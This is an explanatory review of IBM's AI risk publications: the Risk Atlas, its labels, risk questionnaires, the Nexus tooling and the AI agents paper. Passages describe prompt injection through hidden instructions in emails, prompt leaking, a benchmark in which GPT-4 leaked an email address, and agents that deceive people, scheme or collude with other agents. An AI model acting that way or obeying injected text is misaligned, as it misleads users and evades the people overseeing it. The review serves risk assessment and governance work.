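The white paper mostly refers readers to another IBM document, *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, for its views on regulation. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, a web article by the guide's authors, summarises the position that governments should regulate AI according to the risk and context of each use, regardless of the technology, and should focus on deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. The guide recommends that policymakers promote transparency, use flexible approaches,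 distinguish between business models, and study emerging risks carefully.

There is a good case for regulating by use, since the severity of a risk depends on how the model is used. But the focus on deployers is convenient for IBM, which develops and sells foundation models, because many of the duties would fall on its customers. Deployers also can't deal with every risk. A hospital that licenses a model can have doctors review its answers, but it can't filter the training data or search it for poisoned samples. For risks from the training data, the hospital depends on what the developer has done and is willing to disclose.

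## The AI Risk Atlas, the paper on AI agents, and the reception

IBM turned the white paper's tables into a public online catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. Bagehorn and colleagues, a team of twenty IBM researchers, write that the white paper and its companion post "provided the foundation" for the atlas. IBM's earlier toolkits, such as AI Fairness 360, didn't cover generative models at first. People were also naming new risks faster than anyone could measure them.

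The team had three aims. The first was to give people a shared vocabulary for AI risks in a single source. The second was to find the risks that still lacked measurements and mitigations, so that researchers could work on them. The third was to help companies govern AI by use, which means working out which risks matter for a particular application. The white paper had started on the first aim but did little for the other two.

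It is unclear when the Atlas began. The reference list of *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* dates it to 2023, before the February 2024 white paper. But the record for environmental impact in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* has a creation date of 6 March 2024. If 2023 is right, the Atlas probably drew on an earlier draft of the white paper.

### What the Atlas contains

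An Atlas entry describes a risk, explains why it is a concern, gives a public example if there is one, and links to related risks in other lists. The linked risks are not always equivalent. The entry on hallucination, for instance, links to "confabulation" in the framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. Confabulation is another name for hallucination, but overreliance is a different problem, in which users believe a model too readily, and the Atlas has its own entry for it.

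The July 2025 version has 95 risks, almost twice as many as the white paper's 49:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | Data bias, data poisoning |
| Inference | 18 | Prompt injection, personal information in prompts |
| Output | 21 | Hallucination, toxic output |
| Non-technical | 18 | Legal accountability, job losses |
| Agentic | 22 | Misaligned actions, redundant actions |

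The first four categories keep the white paper's sorting by stage, with "non-technical" replacing "challenges". The fifth is for AI agents, which can take actions as well as generate content. IBM added it between March and July 2025, but the guide to the Atlas in IBM's open-source tools still describes four categories.

### How the labels changed

IBM kept two of the three labels and changed "new" to "specific". It defines specific risks as "new risks specifically associated with generative AI" on the web page for the catalogue that Bagehorn and colleagues describe.

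That definition still includes the word "new", but the emphasis has moved from when a risk appeared to which kind of model has it. This is an improvement because toxic output, for example, is older than foundation models, as Tay showed, but specific to generative models.

IBM also reclassified several individual risks:

| Risk | In the white paper | In the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing personal information | New | Amplified |
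| Legal accountability | New | Amplified |
| Retraining on a model's output | New | Amplified |
| Prompt-based attacks | One new risk | Four specific risks in March 2025, and nine prompt attacks by July |
| Hallucination | New, under value alignment | Specific, under robustness |

The first two changes of label are easy to defend. Older models could also leak facts about people in their training data, and it was already hard to say who was responsible for a badly documented model. The change for retraining is more debatable, since the white paper's version of that risk depends on generated output. But older systems could also be trained on their own mistakes, as when a recommendation system trains on clicks on its own suggestions.

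Splitting up prompt-based attacks was overdue because they need different defences. In prompt injection, the attacker manipulates the input text to make a model produce unexpected output. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to extract the hidden instructions a company has given the model. A company can limit the damage from leaking by keeping secrets out of those instructions, but that doesn't stop injection.

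Moving hallucination to robustness also makes sense, since making things up is a failure of accuracy more than of values. The value alignment group is still mixed, though, because it now includes over- and under-reliance, which are partly the user's fault.

The March 2025 definitions from Bagehorn and colleagues cover 67 risks: 11 traditional, 32 amplified and 24 specific. Amplified risks are now the largest group, whereas new risks were the largest in the white paper. Most of this change comes from added entries.

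IBM did not relabel output bias, spreading disinformation or toxic output, and disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes still have different labels.

Bagehorn and colleagues don't explain any of these changes, and the labels are too unstable to base a company's controls on. If a company had decided in early 2024 to give every "new" risk an extra review, exposing personal information would no longer have qualified a year later, even though a leak would have done just as much harm.

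The definitions also needed better proofreading. In the March 2025 list, the entry on extraction attacks opens by defining an attribute inference attack, which has its own entry. The entry on prompt priming, where a prompt steers a model towards revealing information similar to the prompt, states a concern about jailbreaking instead. These slips are small, but they matter because the catalogue is meant to give people a shared vocabulary.

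### Finding the risks that matter for one use

IBM's commercial watsonx.governance software includes a questionnaire, the Risk Identification Assessment, so that teams don't have to discuss all 95 Atlas risks for every project. An employee answers questions about a planned use, and the software copies the risks that may apply into the project's record. The project's owner then assesses each one and can submit the project for approval. The record stays in the audit trail, so a reviewer can later see which risks the company considered. IBM's description doesn't explain how the software uses the answers to select risks.

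*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by David Piorkowski and three IBM colleagues, describes one way to identify the risks of using a foundation model. It breaks an AI system into six parts that can each bring risks: the general field of use, the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt. Knowledge about these parts is spread across a company. For example, a product owner knows who the users will be, while a data scientist knows what the model's documentation contains. The framework therefore has three questionnaires for different people to answer, covering how to define the use, acquire the model and put the two together.

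To build the questionnaires, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from the Atlas and asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, when each risk would apply. The panel came up with 14 conditions, including that a malicious user who can prompt the model may force it to produce unexpected output. The team then turned the conditions into plain questions with explanatory notes, because the people answering may know little about AI risk.

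The method is easiest to follow with an example. Say an online furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. Applying the published conditions and questions to the shop gives these results:

| Risk | What the shop's staff answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Strangers can type messages to the chatbot and read its replies | Potential risk |
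| Hallucination | The model is generative, and its input includes text that people wrote | Potential risk |
| Toxic output | The model's documentation doesn't say whether anyone screened the training data for hateful content | Potential risk, because nothing rules it out |
| Restrictions on using the model | The licence allows customer service | No potential risk |

These are only potential risks, so the shop still has to decide how much each one matters. Hallucination probably matters most, because a chatbot that invents a refund policy can cost the shop money. Piorkowski and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's bad advice about plane tickets.

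If the shop later gives the same model to its warehouse staff, it can reuse its answers about the model and redo only those about the use. The published questions cover whether malicious outsiders could be users of the model, send it text and see its output. But if staff use the model to summarise customers' emails, an attacker could hide instructions in an email without being a user or seeing the summary. The questionnaire would probably miss this kind of prompt injection.

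The framework is a design demonstration. Piorkowski and colleagues haven't tried it with a company or measured how often it flags the right risks. They also leave out non-technical risks, such as job losses, because these don't belong to any one part of a system. Scaling up would also be laborious, since the 55 risks in the training data, inference and output categories would need about 150 conditions, at nearly three per risk.

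### Risk Atlas Nexus

IBM's open-source Risk Atlas Nexus, later renamed AI Atlas Nexus, automates more of this work. In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the risks of a stated use and the mitigations linked to them. The furniture shop could type in a sentence about its chatbot, and a language model would pick out the relevant risks.

An underlying knowledge graph, a database that stores how things relate to one another, connects each Atlas risk to similar risks in other lists, and to benchmarks and mitigations. Bagehorn and colleagues describe two kinds of mitigation. Detectors, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, run alongside the AI system and can check for threats such as prompt injection. Recommended actions, which IBM took from NIST's framework, are steps for people to carry out.

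The links between lists help companies that have already sorted their risks another way. The environmental impact entry, for instance, has an exact match in NIST's list and a related category in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from other frameworks. Companies can also add their own risks and questionnaires.

IBM has also automated the later steps. A language model can help fill in the compliance questionnaire, and a set of AI agents called GAF-Guard can choose the risks and set up monitors for them. Bagehorn and colleagues say human oversight and manual checks are still essential for compliance. But they report no test of how often the language model picks the right risks, and a busy reviewer may accept its list without checking it, a problem the Atlas lists as over-reliance.

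### The paper on AI agents

*AI agents: Opportunities, risks, and mitigations* came out in March 2025. IBM defines an agent as software that uses AI to pursue set goals by acting in its environment, and that can both choose its actions and carry them out. If the furniture shop let its chatbot issue refunds, the chatbot would become an agent, and a mistake could lose the shop money as well as mislead a customer.

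IBM's *KI-Agenten* (2025), the German edition, traces the risks to four characteristics of agents. They can be opaque, because people can't fully see how they work. They are open-ended in their choice of tools, which makes them complex, and some of their actions can't be undone.

In its paper on AI agents, IBM lists only risks that are new or worse compared with its table for foundation models, so a company needs both documents. The list has 22 entries, including challenges and effects on society, of which 16 are amplified and six are new. The Atlas's agentic category also has 22 entries, in similar groups, so IBM seems to have moved the whole list into the Atlas.

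Several of the entries would apply to the refund agent:

- **Function-calling hallucination** is a mistake in the command that an agent sends to another program. The agent might refund the wrong amount.
- **Attacks on external resources** reach the agent through the tools and data it relies on. In IBM's example, an attacker makes an agent post favourable product reviews instead of doing what its user asked.
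- **Redundant actions** waste computing power, and in the worst case the agent repeats the same step for ever.

The agents paper improves on the white paper by giving reasons for its labels, except for the four effects on society. But most of these reasons explain only why agents have a risk, not why the risk is new or amplified. For example, IBM labels sharing confidential information with users as amplified and sharing it with other tools as new, but gives the same reason for both, which is that agents have many components and can perform actions.

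The agents paper also uses "new" to mean missing from the foundation-model table, whereas the white paper used it for risks not known from earlier AI. Redundant actions therefore count as new in the agents paper, even though programs have had infinite loops since the start of programming.

The most important addition is "misaligned actions", which conflict with human values, guidelines or policies. IBM says these can happen when an agent applies a learned goal wrongly in a new situation, chooses its tools in a biased way, deceives people to reach its goal, or compromises its values to work with another agent. They can also happen when people use an agent for something it wasn't meant to do.

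This partly fills the white paper's gap on loss of control. An agent that deceives people and takes irreversible actions is much closer to loss of control than a chatbot that uses profanity. But deception is only one item within one entry, and IBM doesn't mention agents that resist correction or shutdown. It is also odd that IBM labels misaligned actions "amplified", since the white paper had no entry on deception to amplify.

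The warning is even weaker in the German edition. The English text describes an agent "developing the capacity for scheming". The German edition translates "scheming" as making plans and splits the sentence into two bullet points, so the second reads like a description of ordinary work.

Most of IBM's mitigation advice in the paper on AI agents is more practical than the white paper's nine guardrails, few of which are instructions an engineer could follow. IBM recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs and limiting it to what its user has permission to do. It also recommends testing each component separately and then together. To catch endless loops, developers can track the time spent, the text processed and the number of failed attempts.

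The advice on deception is thinner. IBM suggests tuning models to reduce value alignment risks and having people check that an agent's actions are appropriate. It also recommends reviewing the full record of an agent's steps to see whether each one brought it closer to its goal. This is a good way to find wasted steps, but a successful lie also brings an agent closer to its goal, so reviewers would need to check separately whether each step was honest.

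### Reception

Much of the visible use of this work is IBM's own. The company has built the Atlas into watsonx.governance, its guide to the Atlas refers readers to the white paper, and IBM's *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI* recommends the agents paper. Bagehorn and colleagues write that many enterprise customers have used the Atlas to reason about their risks, but they don't name any or say what any of them changed as a result.

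The most detailed outside judgement comes from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* ranks the Atlas "among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks" and praises it for covering agents. Eticas complains that sorting risks by stage makes the Atlas harder to match to regulation. It also objects that IBM's emphasis on automated detection gives too little weight to governance and process, where it has seen many failures begin.

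That objection is only partly fair. The Atlas lists seven governance risks and six more for agents, and Nexus recommends steps for people as well as software. But the framework by Piorkowski and colleagues leaves out the non-technical risks, and IBM's newest tools focus mostly on automation.

Eticas has its own taxonomy to promote, which IBM has included in Nexus, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, it makes a good broader criticism that most risk lists name risks without showing how to test for them. Eticas shows how to test for leaks of personal data, which it treats as an exact match for an Atlas risk. It uses published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, in which testers gave the model an email address and then tried to get it to reveal the address. The model did so in 0% of trials at first, in 51% after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% after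 seeing three.

These figures are too old to be a good guide to current models, but they are better evidence for the risk than the white paper's own example, the ChatGPT leak caused by an ordinary software bug. They also show why a yes or no on a questionnaire isn't enough, because the same model looked safe or very unsafe depending on how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues created AIRO, a standard way to describe AI uses and their risks so that computers can process the descriptions. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), they report that IBM reused AIRO in Nexus. They also describe the Atlas's five categories and note that it is machine-readable, unlike most risk taxonomies. They cite IBM's reuse as evidence that AIRO is useful, but they don't assess whether the Atlas has the right risks or labels.

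The connection to the MIT AI Risk Repository is weaker evidence of outside interest. The repository draws on 74 frameworks, but it is unclear whether IBM's is one of them. The links in Nexus show only that IBM has matched its own entries to MIT's categories.

Eticas and Golpayegani et al. both discuss the Atlas and cite the 2025 research paper about it. Neither reviews the white paper, so there is little independent judgement of it to report.
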